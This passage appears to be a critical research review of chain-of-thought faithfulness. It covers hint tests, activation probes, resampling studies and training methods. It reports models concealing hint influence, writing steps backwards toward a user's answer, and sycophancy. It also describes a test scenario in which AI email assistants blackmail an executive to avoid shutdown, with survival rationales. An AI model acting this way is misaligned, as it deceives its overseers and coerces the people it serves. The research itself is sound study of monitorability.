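Boppana and colleagues print an example of each kind. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% before the first step and stayed there throughout. The other question was about the output of a print command in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the answer for Python 2 rose to 90% as R1 went through the options, so a program that stopped at that point would have returned the wrong answer. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too.

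For the first example, "performative" is a fair description of the text, but it needn't imply an intention to mislead. Reward training reinforces everything in a correct response, including repetitive text. Boppana and colleagues make a related point using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which a good speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and says no more than necessary. Rewarding correct answers encourages true and relevant text, since false or irrelevant steps tend to lead to wrong answers. It does little to discourage text that is too long or that mentions the conclusion late. Cox and colleagues add that a model that is confident from the start may benefit from returning to its first answer after a mistake in the written steps, which would produce a correct answer that doesn't follow from the text.

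A more precise test would compare each confident response with and without the remaining text, and count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong when the text is included. *Drop the Act* goes further by training a model to leave such text out.

### Turning activations into sentences

The probes so far can only choose from a list that the experimenter wrote in advance, such as yes or no, or A to D. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that restriction at Anthropic. They trained two copies of a language model together. One, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor R, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

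‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The idea is that a description from which the activation can be recovered must contain much of its information.

This formula doesn't require readable text, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on ordinary summaries of the preceding text, then penalised drift from that style. With the summaries alone, the reconstructor explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and after full training it explained 60% to 80%.

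One of their tests resembles the search for an answer before the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the description of the model's activation already mentioned a rabbit, and the second line ended with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference, only at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. This test avoids the main weakness of the yes-or-no experiments because the steering stopped before the model wrote the second line, so it can't have acted directly on the final word.

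The descriptions also contain false claims. Given a text about a dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right, and that claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means.

The worry that a probe does its own computing is also much more serious for a verbaliser. It starts as a full copy of the model, so it could decode 17, 24 and a multiplication sign from an activation and write "408" before the model had multiplied anything. Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because the reconstructor could work backwards from the description. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe as an early result in *Circuits Updates*, is simpler and carries less of this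 risk. It multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix for that layer to find which words the activation is likely to promote later. The matrix is calculated by measuring how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computation and averaging the results over many texts. In their tests, the lens found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. It can name individual concepts but can't describe how they fit together.

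Demand for such tools is growing because the newest models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into its chain of thought. He gave this as one reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to focus on safety work with near-term uses, including monitors that inspect activations directly. Most of the probe experiments above used much weaker models, so answers that are readable before the first step are probably more common now. Unwritten reasoning is also harder to verify. When a model writes its reasoning down, researchers can compare a translated activation with the text, but when a thought never appears in the text, they can only intervene, as with the rabbit and the mouse, and see whether the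 model's behaviour changes as predicted.

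## Altering the question, the steps or the activations

An experimenter can change the question, the written steps or the activations. Changing the question is easiest because it requires no access to the model's internals. It has also produced the best-known evidence that chains of thought leave out factors that influenced the answer.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023) put misleading cues into prompts, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their chains of thought and often argued for the option the cue favoured. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of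 the time, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young tried similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 four-option questions, once without a hint and once with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method accepted any chain of thought that contained telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and used a panel of three other models to judge the rest.

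| Hint in the prompt | Switched answers | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrases and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this option | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Tags near the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
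| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |

The sixth hint changed 186 answers. It only moved the wrong option to position A, so it added no text that the model could have mentioned.

The two methods give rates that differ by 43 points for the professor hint. A model may write that the professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as a mention, but a judge may decide that the argument doesn't rely on the professor. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on whether a model only has to mention the hint or has to say that it affected the answer.

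The low rate for the earlier conversation may be partly an artefact, because models sometimes change an answer by chance and then have no influence to report. The 186 switches after reordering give a rough upper limit on the number of chance changes. If 186 of the 650 switches were also due to chance, the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' scores ranged from 40% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and had almost no relation to model size. R1 scored 75%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader criterion, so the higher score doesn't show that R1 has become more open. Several models mentioned hints in their reasoning but hardly ever in the final answer. For GPT-OSS 120B, the rates were 93% in the reasoning and 0% in the answer.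 Young interprets this as suppression, but the evidence is weak because a final answer may contain little more than the chosen option and a short justification.

Reasoning models do better on this test than ordinary ones. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often, even after allowing for false positives. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* applied the test to newer models and found that every Claude model acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. Twenty other models showed the same pattern, though often with few examples of correct hints. Perhaps a model can easily find a good argument for a correct answer, and so doesn't need to mention the hint. The newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models show only a summary of their reasoning, which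 may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

Models' stated reasoning also leaves out influences that researchers did not introduce. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models comparison questions in both directions, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and neither mentions whatever made the model favour "yes".

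The activations may show that a hint shaped the answer when the text doesn't. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on the residual stream to detect this kind of rationalising, and some of the probes detect it before the model writes its first step.

### An unmentioned hint can work through the steps

If a prompt says that a professor favours B, the model may recall facts that support B and not reconsider C. The hint then influences the answer through these steps, even if the written reasoning never mentions the professor.

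In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) supported their objection to hint tests with experiments. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that hint tests classed as unfaithful were faithful by other tests. They also used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate stage, and found that hints can act through the chain of thought even when it doesn't mention them.

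Their result with a measure called faithful@k is less convincing. The rate at which models mention hints rises to as much as 90% in some settings, but any measure that needs only one success among k samples, like pass@k, rises with k. A model that mentions the hint in 20% of its responses would reach 89% with ten samples, although a reader who sees one response would usually find no mention.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced a hint's influence on a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. They gave a 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model multiple-choice questions, running each 100 times with a hint that a professor supported a wrong option and 100 times without it. On 40 questions, the model chose that option at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each of these, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without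 mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first few sentences of that chain of thought, and had the model complete it 100 times.

The more sentences the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They also found that hinted responses used "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint may work partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

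This is good evidence that the steps led the model to the answer. It is weaker evidence about how the hint affected the steps, because the experimenters chose chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer, and such text would tend to lead to that answer even if it came from an unhinted run. A useful comparison would be to transplant chains of thought from unhinted runs that ended in the same wrong answer.

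In another experiment, Qwen3 8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name and email address. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason for such decisions. But the names changed which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning, such as remarks that the candidate was overqualified. Across eight résumés, these changes statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women's and White men's names, and the effect was significant for five of the eight. A reader could therefore see considerations that affected the decision, but not why the model raised them for one candidate and not another.

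Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to people who monitor a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) which suggest that chains of thought might contain enough information for monitoring in practice.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models with yes-or-no decisions from seven datasets. For example, a model reads a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The similar question uses another profile from the same data that differs in at most two features. Five other models predict the first model's answer to it, with and without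 seeing the explanation.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The results were similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users.

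An explanation could help simply because it contains good medical reasoning that any competent model would follow. To rule this out, Mayne and colleagues also used explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, so a model's own explanation seems to contain some information about that model that other models can't supply.

For the ten models listed individually, between 6% and 15% of explanations also misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men, although the numbers were still equal.

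Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become uninformative as models stop falling for hints, while their own measure still works. But that measure doesn't test whether the written steps produced the answer. A model could decide first, describe its criteria accurately afterwards and get a high score.

### Cutting the text short and planting mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether the steps matter by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and not at all for others. This agrees with the later probe experiments, in which probes could read the answer early for recall questions and much later for hard science questions.

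Lanham and colleagues also found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger models in the same family. They suggested that large models can often answer without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports a retest on other model families, in which this measure of dependence closely tracked accuracy. A low score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy for the model.

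*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) makes a more basic objection. In its thought experiment, someone asks you which language people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just before the last word of your answer. If you say "French", you contradict your stated reasoning and the experimenter records you as unfaithful, but to pass the test you would have to say "Italian", which you know is false. A model that ignores a planted mistake may be in the same position. The objection is weaker when the model changes its answer to fit the mistake.

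The essay also points out that these tests measure whether the answer depends only on the text. An accurate account can therefore fail, for example when the model has already worked out the answer before writing. A misleading account can also pass if it carries a hidden message that readers miss. In an edit, the author withdraws the essay's description of how Turpin and colleagues' experiment worked but stands by the overall argument. The essay's claim that models need special training to benefit from filler tokens is now out of date.

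### Letting the model write the alternative

Resampling avoids putting foreign words into the text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, stopped a chain of thought just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of a different meaning, and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

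importance = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of answer a after a different sentence, and q(a) is its share after the original sentence. Suppose the original sentence leads to the answer 19 in 80% of continuations and 20 in 20%, while other sentences lead to 19 in 40% and 20 in 60%. The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. It would be zero if the original sentence and the other sentences led to the same shares.

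One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each give 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model switched to converting the number to decimal. Continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. Forced answering did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model still couldn't give the correct answer immediately after switching methods.

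The two measures also disagree in general. Calculations mattered most under forced answering, but plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more under resampling. A calculation may be essential but almost inevitable once the model has chosen a plan, in which case most of the effect comes from the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues used 20 responses from the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to ten mathematics problems. The model solved these problems between 25% and 75% of the time, so a single sentence could change its answer more easily than on problems it nearly always solves. The researchers also blocked later text from attending to one sentence at a time. The effects of this blocking correlated with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 responses, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20.

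Even with resampling, the model may write a removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues so kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail, and some of their chains of thought included statements about survival.

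Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the final decision (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was mostly a rationalisation. They add that this doesn't settle whether self-preservation influenced the models, since a motive could act through the activations without being stated.

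In the same scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate, and found that the effect depended on where the sentences came from. Handwritten sentences had no immediate effect on the reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. The two kinds changed the plan about equally often, in 64.7% and 67.4% of cases. Final decisions differed more: handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had almost no effect, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail entirely. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits could easily have concluded that the reasoning text didn't affect the decision.

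### The True-Thinking Score

Altering one step at a time can also understate the importance of steps that duplicate each other. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408, then checks it as 240 + 168 = 408. Changing a number in either calculation may leave the final answer at 408, because the other calculation still supports it. Both calculations would then look unnecessary, although the model may rely on having at least one.

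Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that allows for this. They treat each sentence as a step and alter it by adding a small random number, between −3 and 3, to the numbers in it. If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They then force an answer and measure the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full chain of thought. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. For each context,

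effect = |probability with the original step − probability with the altered step|

The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two effects:

score = ½ × (effect in intact context + effect in altered context)

| Example of a step | Effect in intact context | Effect in altered context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second calculation of the answer | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| A remark the model doesn't use | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

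The second calculation gets a high score because it can correct the answer when the first is wrong, even though it barely matters when the first is intact. The remark doesn't matter in either case, and its score falls under 0.005, the cut-off below which Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative.

On competition problems from MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps fell below the cut-off, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the steps below the cut-off were calculations. In older and smaller models, some of the self-checks were decorative too. Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported in a post about the study that this was true of about 12% of self-checks in a distilled Qwen model and 21% in a small Nemotron model. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the distilled Qwen model's steps scored above 0.3.

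These shares probably overstate how much of the text is useless, because the score depends on an answer forced immediately after the step. An early step that only helps later would score close to zero. For example, the model can't answer correctly right after deciding to convert 66666 to decimal, and it couldn't without that decision either. Zhao and colleagues report that later steps score higher on average, which is what we would expect if the score undervalues early steps. Small effects can also add up, as they did in the experiment with transplanted hints, where no single sentence was decisive.

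In a pruning experiment that tested many steps at once, Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from the remaining text. Accuracy stayed almost the same, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the model didn't need the low-scoring steps to answer once it had the others, but it may still have needed some of them to write the others. For example, a plan becomes redundant once the calculation it led to is complete.

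Training on pruned text partly answers this objection, because the trained model has to write the shorter version itself. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 of its own pruned solutions. On MATH, the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488 and accuracy stayed at 88%. The abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but a fall from 732 to 488 is a cut of about one-third. Training on solutions that were short for other reasons gave a similar length, 496 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. The score therefore identifies text that the model can learn to omit, but only about a third of the tokens.

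### Checks that find nothing wrong

A check can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer, as with R1's late correction on the Python question. The True-Thinking Score is meant to cover such cases by altering the context to introduce an error for the check to catch. Zhao and colleagues show examples in which the earlier numbers are wrong and the check is right, but the model still gives the wrong answer, which is evidence that models can ignore their own checks. However, the model wrote the check before the experimenters introduced the error, so the check doesn't mention a conflict. In the base-16 problem, by contrast, the model found 19, noticed that this disagreed with its earlier 20, repeated the arithmetic and explained the difference. A fairer test would introduce the error first and then have the model write a new check.

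As in the Paris example, a low score can also mean that the model noticed an altered number and corrected it.

### Steering a model to use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations that determines whether a model uses a step. They averaged the activations at the last token of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. They called the result the TrueThinking direction and tested it on steps with altered numbers.

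In the first test, the model answers correctly despite the flawed step. The experimenters add the direction to the step's activations and count how often the answer becomes wrong, which should happen if the model starts to follow the flawed step. In the second test, the flawed step has misled the model, so they subtract the direction and count how often the answer becomes correct. They compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length. The direction comes from AMC problems, and the figures are for whichever layer worked best.

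| Problems | Model | Became wrong, random | Became wrong, TrueThinking | Became correct, random | Became correct, TrueThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Qwen 7B | 4.0% | 55.0% | 26.9% | 55.7% |
| AMC | Llama 8B | 3.5% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| AMC | Nemotron 1.5B | 4.5% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| MATH | Qwen 7B | 2.0% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 5.0% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
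| MATH | Nemotron 1.5B | 21.5% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |
| AIME | Qwen 7B | 1.5% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 53.6% |
| AIME | Llama 8B | 2.5% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 47.1% |
| AIME | Nemotron 1.5B | 6.5% | 39.0% | 76.5% | 91.2% |

In the first test, the TrueThinking direction often turns a correct answer into a wrong one, even on problems that weren't used to build it, while random vectors rarely do. The test would be more convincing if it counted only the wrong answer that the flawed step implies, rather than any wrong answer.

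The second test is weaker than the paper suggests. Zhao and colleagues describe the effects as far stronger than those of random vectors. That is fair for Qwen, but for Llama on MATH the difference is small (54.2% against 47.9%). Almost any disturbance may make a flawed step harder for the model to read, so that it goes back to the answer it would have given without that step.

They also applied the direction to correct checks that a model was ignoring. At the best layer, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers. It also increased attention to the steered step by 193% on average. Directly scaling up attention to a step at one layer usually had a smaller effect, so the direction probably does more than raise attention there.

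### Swapping features and tracing circuits

Experimenters can also copy activations from a run with worked steps in the prompt into a run without them. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) did this with two small base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K word problems. The prompt in the first run had three worked examples before the question, and the prompt in the second had only the question. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations at the last token into features, copied some features from the first run into the second, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

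In the larger model, copying two features could raise the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, making it about 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, copying features gave no reliable gain and often did harm. Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread across many features. The results could equally mean that their way of ranking features doesn't find the ones that matter.

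They also conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models, but the experiment can't show this. They copied activations only at layer 2 and only at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. The gain shows that worked examples in the prompt add useful information to those activations, but that information could be about the expected format. The gain may also be small in absolute terms, because it is a 25-fold increase in a very small probability.

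Anthropic's circuit tracing addresses more directly whether a model's reasoning is genuine, because it compares what the model writes with an account of how it computed the answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more interpretable copy made of features, then graph which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. They test parts of the graph by suppressing features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

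They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises three of the cases. On a simple problem, the written steps matched the graph. On a harder one, the model wrote that it used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed. When the user supplied an expected answer to the harder problem and asked the model to check it, the model worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that led to it.

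The harder problem, which involved the cosine of a large number, shows how a model can work backwards. Suppose the task is to multiply a cosine by 5 and round down, and the user expects 4. The model can't easily compute the cosine, but it can divide 4 by 5 and write that the cosine is 0.8. The next line, 5 × 0.8 = 4, is correct arithmetic and gives the user's answer. Someone who read only the text would see an ordinary calculation with one unexplained number.

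This is the most direct evidence in this group that a model can write steps in one order and compute them in another. It also explains the hint experiments better than simple omission does, because here the model built its argument from the number in the hint. But the evidence comes from a few prompts on one older model. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that people need hours to understand each graph. Suppressing a feature can also change how the rest of the model works. As nostalgebraist notes in the essay, later components often compensate for a missing one, so an edit to the activations that has no effect is as hard to interpret as an edit to the text that has none.

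## Training experiments that change what is rewarded or imitated

Some researchers use probes and ablations to study how a trained model uses its reasoning steps. Others change the training itself, by rewarding some property of the steps or by giving the model faulty steps to imitate. If a model learns just as well from faulty steps, it can't have been learning from what the steps mean.

### What a reward can check

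A reward based only on the final answer does not score the steps, as in the 17 × 24 example. If a model can reach the answer without the steps, the training does not favour steps that help over steps that don't.

One remedy is a format reward. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.2 to the reward of any response with one non-empty block of reasoning followed by one block with the answer. This can't ensure that the reasoning is meaningful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) gave models a template containing the placeholder "reasoning process here". After reward training on a number puzzle, a small Llama model just copied the placeholder and then answered, which would have earned a format reward.

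Rewards for correct steps are stricter. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a second model to check each sentence against the source text, cuts the response at the first unsupported sentence, and has the model continue from there. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises unsupported steps but keeps the credit for valid partial derivations. These rewards should make arguments sounder, but a sound step can still contribute nothing to the answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model evaluates only the text, not the computation behind it. Researchers need a way to measure how much a step contributes to the answer before they can reward that contribution.

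### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues propose two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) uses forced answering. Let p_k be the probability of the model's own final answer after the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a chain has four tokens, and the answer's probability after each token is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, JS(0.1, 0.9) is about 0.37, so the CIR is about 0.18. If the probability had been 0.9 from the start, the CIR would be zero.

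Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can get the same answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o mini to answer from what is left, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. For example, "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, add them" leads to 408 either way, while "multiply the two numbers carefully" is useless without the question. The measure is lenient, since a chain can pass with steps missing.

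The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B separately on 40 puzzle tasks, rewarding correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and the final CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. They then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote reasoning finished about 5 points behind the one that answered immediately. On tasks where either measure had ended high, it finished 18 points ahead. This comparison shows that the low scores mostly identified text the model didn't need.

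CIR and SR sometimes rose instead of falling. On the hardest problems in MATH, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Among the puzzles, both measures reliably rose only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR also generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter model. Reward training seems to raise the two measures when the model needs the reasoning steps and to let them fall when it doesn't.

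Low scores can also mean that the model never learned to use its reasoning. For eight tasks with both measures near zero, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku, the researchers first trained Qwen on worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the answers removed. They then began the reward training. Without this preparation, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With two to eight examples, CIR ended between 0.18 and 0.28 and SR at nearly 0.5. With 512 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR 0.75. The larger sets of examples raised accuracy to between 50% and 63%.

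Written steps could help a lot on these tasks, but reward training alone had not produced them. This fits the limits of the update rule. It also makes it less clear that reward training elicits everything the base model can do, since a handful of demonstrations elicited more.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, view reward training more favourably. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, removing a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time for o4-mini and over 90% of the time for two DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. They conclude that only models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning use their reasoning steps to reach their answers.

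I would not put much weight on this conclusion.

The two R1 models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the same sizes as DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned by imitation. Nemotron-Ultra, which Basu and Chakraborty list as not trained this way, scored 89% on the same test. They classified Grok-4 partly by the behaviour that the classification is meant to explain. On film reviews, where the only answers are "positive" and "negative", removing a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time. Random guessing would change it only about half the time, so many of the recorded changes may be missing or unreadable answers.

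### Rewarding the measures directly

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. To save computation, they measured CIR at only ten points in each chain. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also used a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question. The gains remained with this version. The added rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model almost never solved.

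Yu, Chen and colleagues then tried CIR as a reward on another model, Gemma 3 4B, and tested it on puzzles it hadn't trained on. Their own measure, CRoS, shuffles the lines of the reasoning and leaves their content alone:

score = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(shuffled order)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, computed with a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward is higher for correct responses whose answer becomes less likely when the lines are out of order.

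| Reward added to answer and format | Training puzzles | New puzzles | Average tokens | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% |
| CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because training on CIR lowered accuracy only slightly on the puzzles used in training. The larger drop was on new puzzles, where the model did worse than before any training (37.0%). CIR is highest when the answer stays unlikely until the end, which a model can achieve by writing a short, uninformative text. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only 31% of the CIR-trained model's steps as informative, compared with 52% after training on answers alone.

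Rewarding a model when a planted error changes its answer caused a different problem, because a model that catches the error loses reward. The share of responses containing self-correction phrases fell from 18% to 12%. Optimising any measure of honest reasoning risks teaching the model to score well without reasoning honestly, which would make the measure much less informative.

CRoS has weaknesses. Ruling out four options one by one would score low because the order of the steps hardly matters, even though every step is used. CRoS also measures how a frozen copy of the starting model would use the text, and the trained model may use it differently. The model trained with CRoS mentioned hints more often than the one given ordinary reward training, but it also gave in to them more, with a sycophancy rate of 0.218 compared with 0.139. It also refused fewer unanswerable questions.

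### Filtering out text written after the answer

ProFIL, the method in *Drop the Act*, filters the training samples without changing how correctness is measured. The researchers first used forced answering to label every step after the commitment point as performative. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the starting model's activations, then froze both the probe and the model. During reward training, the probe gives each new response an average score based on the frozen model's activations. If the score reaches a threshold, the response gets a reward of zero and has no direct effect on the weights.

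Suppose four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their advantages, before any division, are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the probe filters out the second response, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The advantages are now +0.75, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, so the padded second response gets no penalty and the concise, correct first response gets a larger boost.

The performativity ratio in the table is the share of text that the probe flags with at least 90% confidence. (It is unrelated to Boppana and colleagues' performativity rate.)

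| Test | Ratio, ordinary → ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary → ProFIL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.006 → 0.000 | 77.8% → 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.267 → 0.076 | 21.4% → 18.3% |
| Tool use | 0.527 → 0.468 | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.016 → 0.008 | 62.4% → 62.4% |

The paper describes these as reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% reduction on GSM8K is a fall from three responses out of 500 to zero, and the 50% reduction on MMLU-Redux is a fall from eight responses to four. The confidence intervals for tool use overlap. LiveCodeBench is the only test with a large and clear effect.

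Accuracy on LiveCodeBench depends on how one measures it. The table shows the final models, which always chose the most likely token, and their scores differ by four problems out of 131. The paper's main table instead gives the highest score each model reached during training with random sampling, which was 30% for the ordinary model and 37% for ProFIL. The highest score across many checkpoints is partly due to luck. Neither comparison is enough to establish whether the filter helps or harms accuracy, especially with one training run per condition.

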